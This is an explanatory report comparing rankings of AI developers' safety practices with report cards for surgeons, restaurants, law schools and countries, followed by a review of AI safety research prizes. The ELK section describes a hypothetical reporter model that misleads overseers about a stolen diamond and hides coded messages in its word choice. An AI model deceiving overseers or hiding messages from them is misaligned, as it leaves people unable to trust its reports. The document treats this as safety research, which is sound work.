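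Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI ranked fourth to seventh, and Meta ranked ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a very high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

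The suggestion is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and Meta doesn't fit it well. Meta had the top score in 2023, but its score halved between 2024 and 2025. Ordinary commercial secrecy could produce much the same pattern. Forum members disclose slightly more than other companies about policies for using their models but less about how they build them, where they have trade secrets to protect and some face copyright lawsuits. The three leaders sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more information before they build products on another company's model.

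### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

A company can be transparent about a policy that commits it to nothing. The nonprofit SaferAI has examined what companies' policies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They ignored system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of these, which would have given them an advantage.

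The 65 criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They form four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Within each dimension, SaferAI weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance. A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

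Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent. No company got more than 10 per cent for having a process to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk. The median for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent, and for having an executive risk officer it was zero. SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark because investors and regulators may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries. The low scores therefore show how far the documents are from that standard, not how dangerous the companies are.

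### How the peer ceiling works

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best-scoring commitment on every criterion. It came to 54 per cent, three times the median. The table below repeats the calculation for five governance criteria, weighted equally for simplicity. The 54 per cent figure uses all 65 criteria and SaferAI's weights. G42 is a technology company from the United Arab Emirates.

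| Criterion (scores in per cent) | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Microsoft | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of managers | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| External audit | 75 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 10 | 46 | 17 | 76 |

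The best company in the table averages 50 per cent, but a company that combined the best commitments would get 76. This combined score selects practices instead of companies. Copying Anthropic because of its ranking would mean copying a framework with no management risk committee. Someone who used the combined score would keep Anthropic's risk officer but take the committee from G42. They might borrow from Naver too, a South Korean company that scored only 10 per cent overall but got 90 for leaving final decisions to its board or risk committee. The combined score also makes it harder for a company to claim that a commitment is impractical, because a competitor has already made it.

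The exact figure of 54 per cent deserves less weight than the idea behind it, because it depends on how finely SaferAI divided the subject. Choosing the best company overall gives 34 per cent, choosing the best in each of the four dimensions gives 37.5 per cent, and choosing the best on each of the 65 criteria gives 54 per cent. Taking the highest score also favours scores that are too high by chance. If twelve companies had made equally good commitments and the scorers' errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the twelve scores would be about 16 points too high on average.

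The best commitments also may not work, either individually or together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest either that the leaders could learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

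SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote, and G42 then came third overall and got the highest mark on two of the five criteria above. The scorers may not have been biased, since people who know what SaferAI thinks a good framework should contain will naturally help to write one that scores well. But any consultant who had studied the criteria would also help to write a high-scoring framework, whether or not the client's daily work had improved.

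The ceiling is most useful for seeing where companies could improve quickly. It is 75 per cent in governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent in risk analysis, against a median of 17. SaferAI interprets this to mean that good governance practices already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI companies haven't adopted them. For risk analysis, the industry may not have developed the methods yet. If that is right, a government could reasonably require internal audits now, while money for risk analysis would do more good if spent on research.

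### Promises on paper

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures written commitments, not conduct. They cite xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. As a result, a careful company with a thin framework will score too low, and a careless company with a detailed one too high. The study also checks only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if it picks a weak auditor.

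Frameworks also change quickly. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it "would" do certain things, and by August it had often changed this to "may". Google DeepMind first said that it will update its safety arguments, then that it may do so if it considers this necessary.

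A score based on wording picks up such changes well. Their implications for safety are less clear, because a company could keep a good practice while promising less. California can now fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. This makes the remaining promises more credible, but also gives companies a reason to make them vaguer.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

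In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure companies' conduct more directly. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

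The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024, excluding journalism and leaks. Two researchers scored the items separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, noticeably less often than in the transparency index. They attribute the disagreement largely to the commitments themselves, such as "advancing privacy".

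The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so, and it might have had good reason to keep its security measures private. Searches also miss information. When Wan and colleagues compared their own search for the 2025 transparency index with an AI agent's, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. Their index also prompted some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their model weights, and 8 of the 13 companies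 it covers now do so. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, but evidently companies will publish some of the missing information when asked.

A company could also get a point without showing that it had kept its promise. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies had no models that produced either and got the points automatically. All sixteen got a point for having a forum for sharing information because they had joined a government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also acted in ways that conflicted with them.

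The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for everyone else. Membership itself helped with the indicator on sharing information about risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 points, too few to explain much of the gap.

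### Do the instruments agree?

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the four instruments. For the AI Safety Index, it uses the December 2025 edition because that is the closest in time to the other scores, although the evidence on the White House commitments is about a year older.

| | Transparency index, 2025 | SaferAI | White House commitments | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
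|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | 83% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | 67% | D |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | – | D |
| Amazon | 39 | 18% | 67% | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – | – | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | – | – | D- |
| IBM | 95 | – | 53% | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73% | – |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | 50% | – |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43% | – |

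Four companies appear in all four columns. Among them, Anthropic ranks first in three columns and second in the other, one indicator behind OpenAI. Meta ranks last in three, but in SaferAI's ratings it scores one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI attributes this to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models.

Rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, gives a fuller picture.

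| Pair of instruments | Companies in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and White House commitments | 8 | 0.86 |
| White House commitments and AI Safety Index | 4 | 0.80 |
| Transparency index and AI Safety Index | 7 | 0.74 |
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index | 5 | 0.70 |
| Transparency index and SaferAI | 6 | 0.54 |
| Transparency index and White House commitments | 6 | −0.26 |

With so few companies, only the correlation of 0.86 is larger than chance would easily produce. It falls to 0.66 without Nvidia and Cohere, which come last in both rankings.

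Agreement among these instruments would mean more if they were independent, but all of them rely heavily on the same public documents. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, which borrowed its method from the index. SaferAI's indicators make up one of the six domains of the AI Safety Index. Agreement shows that different people who read the same documents reach similar conclusions, which is a useful check against careless or eccentric scoring. None of the scorers has compared scores with later harm, so agreement doesn't show that the scores predict it. A company with a large policy department could also rise in several of these rankings at once by producing the kind of documents that all the scorers look for.

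The disagreements are more informative because they often have a traceable cause. xAI came fourth of eight in the AI Safety Index and joint last in the transparency index. It had answered the Safety Index team's survey but had not written a report for the transparency index team. Without xAI, the correlation between the two indexes rises from 0.74 to 0.93. This is one company, and the two teams asked about different things, but it fits the finding that effort drives scores.

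IBM causes the negative correlation at the bottom of the table. It ranks first in the transparency index but last in the White House study among the six companies that appear in both. In 2025 IBM wrote a report that addressed every indicator in the transparency index, whereas the White House team had to search for evidence itself. The transparency index also gives a third of its points for information about data, computing and other inputs, which the White House commitments barely cover.

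The same difference in subject explains why OpenAI ranks behind Google and Amazon in the transparency index. OpenAI got at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, it got 7 points, the same as Anthropic, while Amazon got 5, Google 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. The top of the ranking on these ten indicators is much like the top of the AI Safety Index. The two indexes therefore rank OpenAI differently mainly because it is secretive about training.

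Because the lists differ, companies can quote whichever one flatters them. IBM came first in one and OpenAI in another. All three projects publish their scores item by item, so a buyer can ignore the totals and look up the items that matter for its decision, such as external audits or the reporting of security incidents.

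## Rankings of surgeons, restaurants, law schools and countries

Nobody has yet compared AI developers' scores with the harm their systems later cause. Researchers have made such comparisons for two sets of public scores that date from the 1990s: death rates for heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania, and hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles. The studies of law school rankings and of rankings of national business rules do not measure harm, but they show in detail how ranked organisations respond and, in one case, how the ranker misbehaved.

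### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. A hospital that accepts sicker patients will have a higher death rate, so both states used risk adjustment, which accounts for how ill patients were before treatment. The usual method uses each patient's age and recorded illnesses to estimate their chance of dying, adds up these chances to get an expected number of deaths, and compares that with the actual number.

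Early studies of New York found large falls in deaths after bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected in *Is More Information Better?* that these studies were misleading because they counted only patients who had the operation. A surgeon who turns away the sickest patients can improve the figures without operating any better.

In an example with invented numbers, a region has 200 moderately ill heart patients and 100 severely ill ones. Surgery lowers the death rate from 4 to 2 per cent in the moderate group and from 20 to 10 per cent in the severe group. After the state publishes report cards, surgeons shift 50 operations from the severe group to the moderate one.

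| | Patients before | Deaths before | Patients after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, surgery | 100 | 2 | 150 | 3 |
| Moderate, no surgery | 100 | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| Severe, surgery | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Severe, no surgery | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| All surgery | 200 | 12 | 200 | 8 |
| Everyone | 300 | 16 | 300 | 20 |

The death rate after surgery falls from 6 to 4 per cent, but four more people die overall. Good risk adjustment would cancel the apparent improvement, because the expected number of surgical deaths also falls from 12 to 8. But if the records don't distinguish the two groups, the expected number stays at 12 and the surgeons look a third better. Records often leave out things doctors know, such as how advanced a patient's diabetes is. Even with accurate adjustment, a surgeon may avoid risky patients because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation.

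Dranove and colleagues therefore followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can hardly choose these patients. The data covered about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 970,000 elderly bypass patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in all other states, and measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

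By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4 to 5 per cent healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of getting a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 per cent, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients (those with a hospital stay in the previous year) got fewer angioplasties, which open an artery with a balloon. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4 per cent among heart attack patients. Hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but the increase was statistically insignificant under the other.

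When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, they also found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to the selection of healthier patients, which probably explains much of the fall, but they didn't show that it explains all of it. Deaths fell by roughly a tenth, while the indirect measure of illness shifted only a little, so surgery may also have improved somewhat. Lost operations don't fully explain the harm to sicker patients either. In the main estimates, for every hundred sicker patients there were fewer than two lost procedures but about two more readmissions. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious in treating these patients generally.

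The report cards also did some good, because more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years, which is too short to show whether weak surgeons improved or stopped operating. Its most useful suggestion is to score hospitals on the outcomes of everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation, because a hospital can't improve that score by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the study found no robust sign of the same shift in surgery there.

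### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Most inspections came at random times. Inspectors deducted a fixed number of points for each type of violation, such as 3 for cockroaches.

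Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), analysed inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Compulsory posting of grade cards raised inspection scores by 5.3 per cent compared with the same restaurants' earlier scores, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene, but afterwards revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Scores also bunched at exactly 90, most likely because inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

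Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999 to test whether kitchens had become safer. They compared food-borne illnesses in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and with other digestive disorders, and estimated that compulsory grades had reduced food-borne admissions by about 20 per cent. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, so the 13.3 per cent drop in 1998 amounted to about fifty people. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61 per cent of the policy debates it identified.

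Ho and colleagues re-examined the result with hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and with the illnesses that California law requires doctors and laboratories to report. The longer series showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before grading began. Contamination at a single egg ranch appears to have been the main cause. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in Orange County, which had no grades. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so including it in the comparison made the recovery in Los Angeles look like an effect of the grade cards.

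Ho and colleagues confirmed the problem with a placebo test. They ran the original model again as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. These imaginary grades appeared to cut admissions by 24 to 27 per cent, the same range as for the real grades in Los Angeles.

They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders had changed at the same rate in the comparison region, when one had fallen and the other had risen. The table shows the results with the rest of Southern California as the comparison region (figures are approximate percentage changes after January 1998, and rounding affects the totals).

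| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Food-borne, Los Angeles | −20 | −19 |
| Food-borne, comparison region | −5 | −19 |
| Difference | −15 | 0 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +9 | +8 |
| Other digestive, comparison region | −5 | +9 |
| Difference | +14 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of grades | −28 | +2 |

If the rest of California remains the comparison region, correcting the model lowers the estimated effect of compulsory grades from 27 to 18 per cent, which is still statistically significant. The estimate drops to about 10 per cent and loses significance when the count includes campylobacter, a common food-borne infection that Jin and Leslie had left out. The effect disappears when Southern California is the comparison region.

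Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and Northern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene throughout Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline had begun in 1994. Inspectors also needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

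This doesn't prove that grades fail to prevent illness. In the abstract of an earlier version, Ho and colleagues note that designs that avoid false positives lack the power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most admissions. They also did not test the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Some evidence for grades comes from New York City, which introduced them in 2010. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), researchers compared the city's salmonella infections with those in the rest of the state, and Healio (2018) gives the associated decline as 5.3 per cent. But this study also compares one city with its surroundings, so a regional outbreak or a change in the food supply could distort its result.

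Restaurant grades may also be unreliable. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project reports that his research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York.

### Law schools and reactivity

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, interviewed deans and other staff to study how schools reacted. At the time, reputation surveys made up 40 per cent of a school's score, and most of the rest came from entrance test scores, college grades, graduates' employment and spending. Espeland and Sauder had no comparable group of unranked schools, so they could not estimate how large the rankings' effect was, but they could describe how being ranked changes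 what schools do.

One mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Few survey respondents know much about most of the schools they rate, so they may fall back on last year's ranking. Good students also choose higher-ranked schools, which raises those schools' test scores. The other is commensuration, which turns different qualities into a single number. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural areas is then compared with one that trains corporate lawyers on a single scale that gives the first school no credit for what it does best.

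| What the ranking counted | How some schools responded |
|---|---|
| Reputation among other law schools | Spent money on brochures for the people who fill in the survey |
| Test scores of full-time first-year students | Moved scholarship money from needy students to high scorers, and admitted weaker candidates part-time or as later transfers |
| Share of applicants rejected | Encouraged applications from people with little chance of admission |
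| Graduates in work | Counted jobs outside law, or hired their own graduates temporarily |
| Students per teacher, counted in autumn | Discouraged teachers from taking leave in autumn |

Most of these responses did not improve legal education, and the change in scholarships probably hurt poorer applicants. The responses fit the multitask model, in which people move effort towards whatever earns the reward. Some effects may have been good, since a school worried about its employment figures has a reason to improve its careers office. But Espeland and Sauder also found that careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record their jobs, which left less time for advising students.

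Law schools could raise their rankings most cheaply by changing the figures they reported. *The $8.78 Million Maneuver* (Wellen, 2005), in The New York Times, described how the University of Illinois valued its access to legal databases at an estimated market price of $8.78 million, many times what it paid. This raised its reported spending per student, though it bought nothing more. In 2012 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, fined the same school $250,000 for publishing false test scores and grades. U.S. News had already begun counting part-time students in 2009. After Yale, Harvard and others stopped cooperating in 2022, it relied more on data that schools must report to the association, which can punish them for lying.

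### *Doing Business* and the ranker's own audit

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* reports assessed how easily a firm could operate in each country, eventually ranking 190 economies. Local lawyers, accountants and other specialists estimated how long it would take an imaginary standard firm to register, get a building permit and so on. Governments set up teams to improve their rank. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years, partly through reforms in Delhi and Mumbai, the only Indian cities the reports covered.

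Firms may not have noticed much of this progress. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, 2015) compared the official estimates with what firms told the bank's own business surveys about similar procedures, and found that the estimates were a poor guide to firms' experience. Where officials apply the rules selectively, a firm with connections may get a permit in days while a firm without them may wait for months, whatever the law says. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by rewriting a rule that few people followed.

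The bank suspended publication in August 2020 because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Its internal review found improper changes to the data of four countries. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. The changes to the 2020 edition raised Saudi Arabia by one place and lowered Azerbaijan by six, but did not affect the United Arab Emirates' rank. The law firm WilmerHale (2021), in a report for the bank's board, concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the bank's leaders, who were seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the bank's chief executive and by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her, and the fund's board kept her in office. The bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

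Readers could see each country's figures but not the specialists' individual answers, so they had little chance of finding the changes. The bank also lent money to the countries it ranked and sold some of them advice on reform, which gave it reasons to please them.

### What separates improvement from gaming

A ranking is harder to game when the ranker measures outcomes directly, adjusts them for risk, inspects without notice, and gets its data from someone other than the ranked party. None of the four older schemes met all four conditions.

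| | Outcomes measured directly | Risk adjustment | Inspection without notice | Data from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | Yes, deaths | Yes, but incomplete | No | No, hospitals' own records |
| Restaurants | No, kitchen faults | No | Mostly | Yes, inspectors |
| Law schools | Partly, jobs | No | No | Only reputation surveys |
| Countries | No, rules and estimates | The same imaginary firm everywhere | No | Mostly, from local specialists |
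| AI developers today | Only incidents that become public | No | Only for released models | Partly, from outside tests and journalists |

Direct measurement works best for frequent harms. Los Angeles had several hundred hospital admissions for food-borne illness a year, and researchers still couldn't tell whether restaurant grades had reduced them. The severe accidents that most worry AI safety researchers are far rarer, so anyone ranking nine developers could not wait for enough accidents to compare them. The ranking could use counts of more common events, such as leaks of private data or unauthorised actions by agents, but those counts would now depend largely on what developers disclose.

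No current ranking of AI developers adjusts incidents for the amount and difficulty of their agents' work, as the surgery report cards adjusted deaths for how ill the patients were. The surgery study suggests counting all of a developer's agent work, including work inside the company. Otherwise, a developer could improve its incident rate by moving risky work where nobody counts it. Turning down dangerous work would also improve the rate, but that may be desirable, unlike turning away a sick patient.

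Outsiders can already test a released AI model without notice, since anyone with an account can use it. They need a company's permission to test its unreleased models or internal monitoring. Unannounced inspections can still be lenient, as the bunching of scores at 90 points in Los Angeles shows. A second inspector could reveal this leniency by scoring a random sample of cases without knowing the first score or the grade boundaries.

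Current AI rankings also rely mostly on the companies' own statements rather than independent data. *Doing Business* shows that collecting data from third parties doesn't help if the ranker can secretly alter it. Readers can check the totals of the Foundation Model Transparency Index for such changes, but not the grades of the AI Safety Index.

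## Prizes for AI safety research

A jury for a research prize can read the whole entry and, if the entry is a dataset, run it on a model, while a panel that ranks companies has to infer most of what goes on inside them. The jury's scores should therefore track effectiveness more closely. But it can test an entry only against the objections and models it has at the time. Three AI safety prizes left enough of a record to show how much this limit matters. Later research has superseded parts of the two from before 2025.

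| | Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | SafeBench, results 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants sent in | A strategy for training honest models | A task on which larger models do worse | A test that measures a safety risk |
| Money on offer | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | Up to $250,000 in total | $250,000 in total |
| Judges | The organiser's researchers | A panel of volunteer reviewers | A panel chosen by the organiser |
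| Entries | 197 | 99 | Nearly 100 |
| Awards | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | 11 third prizes | 3 first prizes, 5 second prizes |
| Money awarded | $274,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and under control. In 2022 it was working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to answer questions truthfully when it knows the answer. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the footage looks normal even though the AI may know the diamond is gone. Researchers train a second model, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the diamond.

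People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. A reporter that translates what the AI knows would do well on those cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, and that second reporter would report that the diamond was safe.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), invited training strategies that would produce the honest reporter. A winning strategy had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed, meaning every situation in which a strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. It didn't have to solve the whole problem. An entrant won at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break the proposal. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break.

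Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task, since honest answers ought to contain useful information. In the simplest version, the reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this loophole would nearly always exist and gave such entries a $1,000 honourable mention. Other entrants closed the loophole by restricting the wording of answers and checking them for consistency. ARC could still break these versions, but only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in claims nobody could check, such as claims about what was happening on the dark side of the moon. Because that was a substantial extra assumption, these entrants won full prizes.

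The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won more than $20,000. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a counterexample to each winning family of proposals, so none of them solved the problem by ARC's standard. Some counterexamples were less certain than others. For instance, ARC was unsure whether its counterexample to compressing the AI's internal state was computationally feasible. The contest also didn't require entrants to test their proposals by training a model. ARC wanted strategies that hold up in the worst case, and said such cases might never come up in practice. A proposal with a counterexample could therefore still work in an ordinary system.

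The standard also changed during the contest. ARC could post a counterexample to an idea that several people had submitted, and later entrants had to address it, so an idea that won in January could fail in February. ARC admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win a prize was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC would have awarded Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because his seat on its board was a conflict of interest.

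The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that a major purpose of its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and in this it probably succeeded. The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and the contest received 197 in total. It produced fewer new ideas. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem that it called central to its approach to ELK and that no winning entry had resolved.

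### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as developers train larger ones on more data. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. This matters for safety because such a problem would grow as the technology advanced. Researchers, mostly at New York University and the nonprofit FAR AI, set up a contest, funded by Open Philanthropy, to find examples. They offered ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000.

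Entrants had to supply at least 300 test questions and show how four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 model performed on them. In one winning entry, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" anyway. In another, the model has to say what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, and larger models tended to pick "dog".

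The judging was unusually careful. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) lists six criteria: how strong the trend was, how many kinds of model showed it, how much the task mattered, whether it was new and surprising, how well the questions covered the task, and whether someone could reproduce the result from the description. Anthropic and DeepMind ran the entries on private models, so an entrant couldn't win by finding quirks of GPT-3. Crowd workers answered a sample of the questions to check the official answers, because an entrant could otherwise have produced inverse scaling by swapping "true" and "false" in an answer key. The workers agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time on every winning task.

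The judges also paid out less than a quarter of the purse. They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no second prize or grand prize, mainly because many entries failed to show convincingly that the problem would have serious consequences outside a test.

### Winning tasks that reversed at larger scale

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) soon tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Only four of the tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell and then rose again as model size increased, and on the last it rose throughout. The table shows these results alongside those that McKenzie and colleagues later reported for OpenAI's GPT-4, where available.

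| Winning task | What the model has to do | Performance as PaLM grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | – |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore a command hidden in a text | Falls | – |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Falls | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds something new | Falls | Good |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase differently | Falls, then recovers slightly | Worse than guessing |
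| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Falls, then recovers slightly | – |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, mistakes included | Falls, then partly recovers | – |
| Modus Tollens | Make a simple logical inference | Falls, then partly recovers | Nearly perfect |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Falls, then recovers strongly | – |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then recovers strongly | Perfect |
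| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rises | Nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither the distractor nor the full task, so it answers at random. A medium-sized model learns the distractor (what a beagle is) and consistently gets the answer wrong. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and gets it right. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also found that one solved example in the prompt was enough to make the four remaining declines level off or turn upwards.

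The count of seven reversals in eleven tasks overstates the recovery. On Memo Trap, NeQA, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. If we count only tasks on which the largest model clearly beats the smallest, scale had solved or was solving the problem on just three. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that the tasks are not solved.

The jury had checked that the results held for other companies' models, which is more replication than most prizes require before paying. But it couldn't check models larger than any it had access to, and that was the most important replication for a claim about what happens as models grow. The rubric made this problem slightly worse by reserving the top mark for a clear, unbroken decline. Such a decline over the sizes tested is easy to see and reward, but it doesn't show how larger models will perform.

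Modus Tollens has a different weakness, visible from the start. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a small model that tends to say "Yes" scores close to 100 per cent without reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The trend in the scores was real, but it could reflect a change in the models' tendency to say "Yes" as much as a decline in their reasoning.

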